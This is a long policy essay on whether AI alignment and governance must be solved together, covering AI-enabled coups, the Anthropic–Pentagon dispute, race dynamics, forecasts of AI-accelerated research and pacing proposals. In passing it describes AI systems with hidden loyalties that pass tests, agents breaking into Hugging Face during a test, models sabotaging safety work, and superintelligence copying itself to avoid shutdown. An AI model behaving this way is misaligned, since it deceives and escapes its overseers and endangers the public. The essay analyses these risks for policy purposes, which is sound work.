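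The argument is most convincing for long, complicated plans, which fail if the system keeps pursuing other goals. It is weaker for simpler misuse. A narrow program that predicts which chemicals are toxic can help a murderer without being aligned with anyone's goals, because the murderer needs only a correct prediction.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some safety work may avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, which makes it harder for users to get around its refusals. AI control research develops ways to prevent harm even from a misaligned system, for example by monitoring it closely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more confident about governance measures such as outside risk assessments and liability, which seldom reduce one danger by increasing the other. They don't conclude that researchers should abandon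 alignment, because misalignment may still be the greater danger.

One hard choice is whether an AGI should be able to refuse its makers. A system that firmly resisted misuse could protect the public from a corrupt company or government. But if its designers had mistakenly given it the wrong goals, it might also resist their attempts to correct those goals. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, but anyone who can correct a system can also repurpose it for misuse.

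### Coups without soldiers

People who seize power have always needed help. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government, and they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation and let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

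They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems the company sells to the military, so that they pass every test and then take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power gradually.

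The first two methods need good alignment, since a coup leader cannot rely on soldiers, human or artificial, who might pursue their own aims. A secret loyalty requires especially good alignment, because the system has to behave perfectly until the right moment. But alignment research also offers some protection. A method that could find a hidden goal that arose by accident might also find one that an engineer put there on purpose. Research into detecting goals therefore looks less likely to help a coup leader than research into instilling them.

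To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share access to their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This last proposal conflicts with Dziuda's suggestion to calm the race by limiting the number of developers, which would leave governments fewer suppliers.

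The risks of a human coup and an AI takeover can also rise together. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter argued that a human coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with power and could not easily ask other people to help control it. A ruler who overestimated how well researchers had solved alignment could therefore take power from the public and then lose it to the AI.

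### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Today's imperfectly aligned systems have already caused a serious conflict over who decides what an AI may do. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the basic facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

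These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military was using Claude. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department, and gave it three days to accept his terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security. He also said he might use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The company refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

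The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had banned. A spokesman said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the immediate argument was about who had the right to decide.

The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a supplier that can veto military operations has a great deal of power. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty that the military cannot accept in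 an essential system.

Still, if AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, a supplier, a court or the system itself needs the power to refuse. A company is a poor choice because it answers mainly to its shareholders, but Congress had not clearly given the role to anyone better. Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, so "all lawful uses" could include a great deal of it.

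The courts have not agreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company.

On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's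 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

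Unsolved alignment made this dispute worse. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon could inspect Claude and confirm how it would behave, it would not need to trust the people who trained Claude as much.

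But Anthropic refused partly because it considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and better alignment would weaken that objection, much as Stafford and colleagues feared. It would not address the objection to mass surveillance, which becomes more worrying as the system gets better at it.

### The argument that winning requires alignment

In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that even people who care only about winning should invest heavily in alignment. He thought the main obstacle to using AGI might be that its developer couldn't show it was safe. He doubted that any government, company board or public would accept a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

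Aschenbrenner compared the likely reaction to AI with the reaction to covid, when governments that had shown little concern in February 2020 locked down whole countries a few weeks later. He expected the response to AI to be just as clumsy, but strong enough to stop a developer that lacked a convincing solution to alignment. As AI became more alarming, journalists, employees and national security officials would pressure the companies.

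He also had a commercial argument that does not depend on fear of extinction. A company could not use an AI throughout the economy unless it could stop the AI from breaking the law. Current alignment methods rely on people to notice bad behaviour, and people will not be able to check 100,000 lines of code that they cannot understand. A developer with a solution that experts accepted could go ahead, while one that only thought its system was probably safe might have to wait. A country that wanted to beat China would therefore need better alignment research as much as better chips.

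Events since then partly support him, because poor alignment has sometimes held companies back. OpenAI accepted long delays and high monitoring costs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic postponed its next model partly to improve alignment. But companies also sell models whose safety outside reviewers cannot confidently establish, and they can use a model for their own research before the public knows it exists. If a developer can win the race through internal use, public opposition to a product may come too late. The Pentagon also demanded fewer restrictions on an AI whose maker had warned that it was unreliable for some uses.

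Aschenbrenner, like those who worry about risk compensation, assumes that better alignment will lead developers to use systems they would otherwise have held back. He is right that this is good news if the people who control deployment insist on strong evidence and can recognise it. Developers then have to solve alignment to win, and competition pushes money into alignment research.

If the people who can hold a developer back insist on evidence of safety but cannot judge it well, the developer needs only to look safe. Risk compensation is most dangerous in this case, because partial progress on alignment could lead the developer to use a system that it should have kept switched off. If nobody is holding developers back, as between the bitter enemies in Stafford and colleagues' model, there is no restraint for risk compensation to weaken. Better alignment then makes an accident less likely,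 although it still increases the winner's power.

Frontier developers now seem closest to the case in which people ask for evidence but judge it badly. They have delayed work over safety concerns, so evidence about alignment does affect what they do, but METR could not rely on Anthropic's methods to detect a higher risk. Better alignment tests would strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument but would not settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because even a perfect test of whether a system obeys its owner cannot determine who should own it or what the owner may ask it to do.

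## Must both problems be solved together, and before the transition?

Many people who study AI think the world has to solve the alignment and governance problems together, and before the transition begins. Their argument has five premises:

1. Building AGI without solving alignment could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it.
2. Building aligned AGI without solving governance could also cause a catastrophe.
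3. Each problem is harder to solve while the other is unsolved.
4. Once the transition begins, events will move too fast for people to solve either problem.
5. Some of the possible failures would be permanent.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, solving only one of the problems is not enough. Premise 3 is a reason to work on both at once instead of finishing one first, and premises 4 and 5 are reasons to solve both before the transition.

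The support for premise 3 is mixed. Competition leaves less time for alignment research, and regulators lack a reliable test. But progress on one problem can make the other worse. In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology somewhat safer led rival states to stop waiting and use it. This still supports working on both problems, because rules could hold developers back once they no longer fear an accident.

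### Four cases

Counting each problem as either solved or unsolved gives four cases.

| | Governance unsolved | Governance solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment unsolved** | Developers race to build systems they cannot control | Developers hold back for as long as the rules last |
| **Alignment solved** | AGI obeys whoever gets it first | Developers can build AGI that obeys, and legitimate institutions decide how people use it |

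The world is now in the top left of the table. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways this could end in catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AGI could seize power, or people could use an aligned one to dominate everyone else. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Rapid changes could weaken one part of society after another until they all collapsed. Or people could hand so many decisions to obedient AI that they lost control of their own institutions.

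Solving alignment removes only the first danger, a seizure of power by misaligned AGI. Aligned systems might help with the other dangers, but none of them depends on misalignment. The danger of war could even grow as AI becomes more capable. Nuclear powers deter attack because they can strike back. If AI could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once, and a government that feared this might fire first. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect these weapons even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear of losing them could be enough to make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

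*Alignment is not enough* imagines that one company, Onus, has sole control of an AGI. If Onus handed it to a government that the public would not have chosen, people probably could not take it back. Other companies would also still be trying to build AGI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expresses the hope that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and use their AGI to enforce it. That might work, but it depends on the winners of a race sharing what they had won, and it would make them responsible for policing the rest of the world.

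According to *Alignment is not all you need*, the distribution of power would remain a problem even if every country agreed to deploy only AI that does what its operators intend. A commenter on the post accepted that alignment might be enough if it meant acting in humanity's best interests, but worried that this definition lumps several problems together. Someone would still have to decide what those interests are.

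Solving only governance seems the safest of the three incomplete cases, because people could then choose not to build AGI until they knew how to align it. But the rules might not last. In Gan's example, a pause between two countries becomes unsustainable after roughly two years, and better algorithms bring AGI within reach of more developers each year. Regulators also wouldn't know when to end the pause without a reliable test of alignment.

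Solving either problem reduces the risk of catastrophe more if the other is already solved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unsolved alignment carries a 30% chance of catastrophe and unsolved governance carries an independent 30%. With both unsolved, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Solving either problem first lowers the total by 21 percentage points, and solving the other then removes the remaining 30.

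Needing to solve both problems doesn't always mean people should divide their effort equally. If unsolved alignment carried a 50% chance of catastrophe and unsolved governance an independent 10% chance, the total risk would be 55%. Solving only alignment would cut it to 10%, while solving only governance would cut it to 50%.

### Reasons to finish before the transition

Laws and treaties take a long time to make. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and the treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal to a law in force, which is twice as long as the whole transition takes in Gan's main case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that good legislation needs public debate, which needs openness, but a race encourages developers to keep secrets. The Millennium Project, an organisation that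 studies the future, therefore wants international rules and continuous audits in place before AGI arrives.

Governments can act within weeks in an emergency, as they did when they closed schools by decree during covid. But they can't train inspectors that quickly, or persuade a rival government to admit them.

Another reason to start early, Bostrom argued, is that nobody yet knows who will profit most from working alone. Suppose two countries can share gains worth 100 equally, or race for them. The winner of a race gets 90 and the loser 10, but racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If each country is equally likely to win, racing is worth 40 on average to each, so both prefer an equal share of 50. Once they know who will win, racing is worth 72 to the leader and 8 to the follower, so the leader will refuse an equal share. They could still agree on a split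 such as 75 and 25, but the follower would have to accept an openly unequal deal.

This reason is weaker than it was in 2014, because American leaders already believe they are ahead and want to stay there. An early agreement is easier to make fair, but a later one may be easier to justify, since governments may need to see clear evidence of danger before they will give anything up.

The case for acting early is strongest for failures that nobody could reverse, because society may get only one chance to prevent them. Extinction is permanent, and a regime with obedient AGI might never lose power. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence, since it could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it running.

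But the danger would continue after the first AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a more powerful successor to a safe early system might be misaligned, or that safeguards against misuse might fail after holding for years. Rendall and colleagues warn that success could make people complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have made them too confident in deterrence. Even a solution that was ready before the transition would therefore need continual maintenance.

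### Has the transition begun?

How much time is left depends on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The best outside evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR examined internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

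The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed an unusually strong result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent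 gains.

Both statements can be true. AI might do much of the work behind each improvement without speeding up the pace of improvement, if progress from other sources has become harder. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the October measurements. The report is better evidence about the pace because it rests on measurements. Kavukcuoglu's remark is evidence that the company now considers self-improvement important.

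METR's findings sharply changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used several methods to forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, even if they were the best in the world.

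| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Adjust the group's main model to fit the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

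The same group's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI development. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecasts in August, when even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group now thinks the real pace is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Its forecasts have changed a lot and could change again, and the largest single reason for the latest change was a report on one company.

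The transition, as defined here, begins when AI can automate AI research, and that has probably not happened yet. People still steer most of the work at Google DeepMind, and METR's doubling is much less than full automation would bring. But the transition may be only months away. Lifland and colleagues think companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher. Treaties rarely take less than a year. If the transition is that close, a complete solution to either problem before it begins is very unlikely without a pause.

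### Objections to solving everything first

The systems that researchers most need to align don't exist yet. A method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody can get decisive evidence before such systems exist. If so, solving alignment before the transition may be impossible even with unlimited time.

Their paper contains a partial answer, a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Like Fudenberg and Koh's model, it has a moving limit on how capable an AI can safely be, which Carlsmith calls the safety range. Researchers therefore need to be ready for the next system, but they don't yet need to know how to align every later one. They also need to recognise when the next system would be outside the safety range, and the developer has to be able to stop before building it. A warning is of little use to a developer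 that cannot stop, so much technical safety research depends on governance.

Early rules may also fit later systems badly. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it wrote rules for particular uses of AI, and legislators later had to add others for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a more troubling example. An AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which seems harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. No rule in force when the AI helped could have taken account of a pathogen that did not yet exist.

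This objection is stronger against detailed early rules than against early preparation. A government can train inspectors and give them access to companies without deciding now which capabilities to restrict in 2028. This preparation would still be useful if the forecasts were wrong.

AI itself might help during the transition. It already speeds up some alignment research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can improve political discussion. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments.

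But companies would have to use AI's labour for these tasks while competing with each other. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team that planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher, but it reportedly failed to provide that power and disbanded the team in 2024. Political work has the further difficulty that, although an AI can draft a treaty in seconds, the United States and China would still have to trust each other enough to sign it. Waiting for AI's help is therefore more reasonable for the technical problem than for the political one.

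### Which to do first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI calls this "the only reasonable response". Lifland and colleagues similarly want an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement. Halting first suits the case in which the world solves governance before alignment, but governments would have to achieve the hardest part, a lasting halt, before most of them are convinced they need one.

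Others want to gain a lead and use part of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world would depend on staying ahead of authoritarian countries. In Bostrom's example, a developer with a comfortable lead could stop for several months to install safeguards. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that we would want someone who cared about safety to win if they learned how to align AI, but nobody knew how when the essay appeared. Without that knowledge, a careful developer that wins may still build something dangerous.

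A lead may also be hard to keep, because a rival that steals a finished model can catch up without repeating the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects a company from the most determined state hackers. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal at least the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. A leader that feared theft or sabotage would be reluctant to stop for safety, even if it was far ahead.

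*Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner's 2023 case for investing in alignment, puts alignment first because a developer might not be allowed to use AGI without it. The record since then is discouraging. *Have we already lost?* (2026) judges that the more ambitious technical safety research has largely not paid off, while the time available has shrunk. *What just happened?* praises alignment researchers for thinking seriously about their effect on the world, but argues that alignment research, under any widely accepted definition, is not now reliably beneficial. That judgement seems too harsh for work such as detecting hidden goals, but it is fair to methods that mainly made AI more useful.

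Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want cooperation to replace racing. They start from an example in which two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 for each country, because a race increases so many dangers.

Even on the new numbers, each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), so their argument needs more support. They doubt that arriving first would let a country dominate the others, because a rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. They also argue that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. Each country can then compare mutual restraint, worth 3, with a mutual race, worth 1.

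Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the main reason to race to superintelligence, the belief that it would give its owner overwhelming military power, also makes racing dangerous. A rival that shares this belief has a reason to attack before the leader gets superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think such a war is less likely while politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction and both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman's argument becomes stronger as governments come to believe the forecasts of superintelligence.

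The remaining option is to work on everything at once. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has followed the field since its early years, has long objected to making a race to build friendly AI the main plan. Some researchers who disagree with him about that still want to invest in both alignment and governance. They reason that each person added to one problem contributes less than the last, and that governance can provide more time but a lasting solution has to be technical. Most of the work doesn't require choosing between the two problems, since diplomats and machine learning researchers can seldom do each other's jobs. Political attention is scarcer, and a government campaigning to win the race will find it hard to also campaign for a halt.

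### Doubts about the whole framework

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change the economy because businesses and institutions had to change too. They argue that people will have time to adapt and will remain in control, so policy should make society more resilient instead of preparing for a sudden transition.

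They are right that a capable model does not immediately transform a hospital or a bank. But slow adoption offers little protection from a system that does harm before anyone adopts it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. AI research is also among the fastest fields to adopt AI, because the companies that build AI are its most eager users. Großmann accepts that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but replies that institutions can create new risks as they adapt to new capabilities.

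Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise the opposite worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that solving both problems might not be enough. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work, earns the money and fights the wars, institutions have less reason to serve them. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less accountable to their citizens, and AI could put many more governments in that position.

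People as a whole can lose influence without anyone intending it. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for human managers, so other companies follow. Alignment does not prevent this loss of influence, because it can happen even when each AI obeys its owner and each owner makes a sensible choice. An agreement on the pace of development would only delay it.

Großmann argues that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned. One study compared single AI systems with organisations made up of several, all built from models trained to follow the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that no such study has shown that its individual systems were perfectly aligned to begin with. Obedient AI can also overwhelm an institution just by making something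 easy to do. For example, a public agency that accepts comments from any citizen could stop functioning if AI wrote millions of them.

Whether gradual disempowerment is a failure of governance depends partly on how governance is defined. It is one if governance includes deciding which jobs and powers people should keep, but agreeing only on who builds AGI and how fast would not address the danger. The broader definition doesn't make the problem easier, because voters would have to defend their influence while it was shrinking. They have more power to do so now than they would later, which is another reason to begin early.

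### How complete the solutions must be

Großmann doubts that anyone can solve alignment completely. People disagree about what AI should do, their values change, and AI may itself change those values. Also, for sufficiently general programs, no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether a program has a given property, such as never causing harm. This rules out a universal test for alignment, but it does not prevent engineers from building a particular program whose safety they can prove. Similarly, they can prove that many individual programs will finish running, even though no method works for all programs.

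Partly solving both problems can be better than completely solving one. In the example with two 30% risks, halving both lowers the total risk from 51% to about 28%, while eliminating one leaves 30%. The difference is small, but people are more likely to achieve two partial solutions than one complete one. Partial progress on both also avoids the worst effects of risk compensation, provided that the rules hold developers back until the safeguards are good enough.

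Solving both problems together therefore need not mean solving them fully. Premises 1 and 2 are well supported as claims about what could happen, though nobody knows how likely it is, and premise 5 is hard to dispute in the case of extinction. Premise 3 is mostly right. Premise 4 is the least certain, because it depends on the speed of the transition and on how much AI can help. If it is false, that would justify a later deadline only for alignment, since countries would still need time to build enough trust to stop.

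Carlsmith's model suggests that, at each step, developers need to know how to handle the next system, and someone needs the power to stop them if they don't know. This is a more realistic requirement than solving everything in advance. OpenAI stopped its own most advanced training for 11 days in September, but nobody could have made its rivals stop too.

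## Proposals that tie the pace of development to evidence of alignment

A company that finds its own model alarming can stop work on it, but it has no power over its rivals. Several proposals from 2026 would give that power to someone, usually a government. A workable proposal has to specify what triggers a slowdown, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and what developers must do next.

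*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett of GovAI, answers all three questions. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model has them, its developer and competitors would all pause some of their work until adequate precautions are in place. Testers already know how to run these tests, but deciding when to resume is harder because someone has to judge whether the precautions are good enough.

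### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

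The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, and they did not propose what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide on one. This made the letter easy for rivals to sign. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a Google vice president who works on AI safety. The request is also consistent with the case for preparing early, but it achieves nothing unless the government wants the tools.

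Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", though within weeks OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The letter's use of "pacing" is vague. Lifland and colleagues use the word for controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a certain level of capability. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not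 training a model". A company with strong evidence that its model was safe could go ahead under Amodei's definition but might still have to wait under Lifland's. The letter is therefore weak evidence that its signatories would support any particular law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

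Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This step addresses hidden capabilities, because an evaluator inside the company could report new capabilities within weeks, soon enough for pacing to last in most of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. But the evaluator has no power to stop anything, and the step does not require a company to wait when the evidence of alignment is poor.

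Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires it, under threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI companies paid them well, they would depend on the people they were judging, but many would eventually apply to join the company if they earned a fifth of what the staff at the next desk did. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

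So far METR has not behaved like Arthur Andersen. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report was sharply critical, but the review did not delay a product. An evaluator whose report could delay a model worth billions of dollars would face much more pressure. A government could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee charged to all frontier AI companies.

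More broadly, Karpf argues that AI companies should not design their own regulation. He points to the Federal Trade Commission, which could be much more aggressive in holding them liable for harm. That might work well for harms a company can pay for, but it would do little about a catastrophe.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks he wanted tests to cover: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November essay went further and outlined a law with five principles:

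1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The country paces the frontier as a whole.

The plan would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

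A large jump in capability triggers the wait, so nobody has to prove that the new model is misaligned. The wait gives people time to examine the model before it can influence its successor. This matters because a misaligned model doing AI research could sabotage safety work or pass its own goals on to the next model.

In Gan's model, if all capability research stopped for 60 to 90 days at the start of the transition while safety research continued, the extra knowledge would make later systems 16 to 23% less dangerous. This is a rough upper limit on what one wait could achieve, because in practice the company would keep doing research with its older models. It would then lose less than the full 60 to 90 days, and safety researchers would gain less.

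The rule would also need a definition of "much stronger". If it applied to any model at least 20% better than the last, a company could train three models, each 10% better than the one before, and never have to wait. The government could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait. It would still need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

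### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that an industry or its largest companies have shaped to serve their own interests. A company worth over a trillion dollars can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can.

Critics who want stricter regulation share the suspicion. Karpf writes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require its rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company filed confidentially to go public.

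The charge is weakest where it concerns small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers with very large revenues or research budgets, so most start-ups would be exempt. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the September plan. Their response is hard to explain if the plan mainly helped Anthropic at their expense, but easier to explain if all the leading companies would benefit from keeping newcomers out.

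A stronger version of the objection applies to the speed limit. If every company has to wait equally long, the leader stays ahead, so it can support the rule out of self-interest as well as caution. Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning the race.

Two parts of the November plan would be odd choices for a company that wanted only to protect itself. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with the law. The confidential bill that Anthropic circulated earlier would have overridden some state laws, so critics had reason to press the company, and its public position is now better.

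Sacks and Karpf start from a similar suspicion, but Sacks prefers to leave safety to the companies, while Karpf wants the government to take charge of it instead. If the worry is that powerful companies will bend the rules in their favour, Karpf's answer makes more sense, because companies that regulate themselves have even more control over the rules.

### Four ways for a government to set the pace

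The AI Futures Project has proposed both an international plan and domestic rules. In the international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China reach an agreement before either seriously regulates its own companies. The agreement starts the slowdown, and the threat of losing their computing power keeps both sides from cheating. This directly addresses the fear of a foreign rival, but it requires two governments that distrust each other to agree first.

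In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that it might be better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. They described four options after about a week's work and called them tentative.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier capabilities, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | How companies use their computing power |
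| Minimum shares | Use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | The shares, and whether companies publish the code and results |
| Older models for research | Automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months | Which models do the research |
| Risk cap | Keep their estimated risk below a limit, for example 1% existential risk a month | The company's safety case |

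They would start with the pause as a stopgap, then replace it with either the minimum shares or the rule about older models, and work towards the risk cap.

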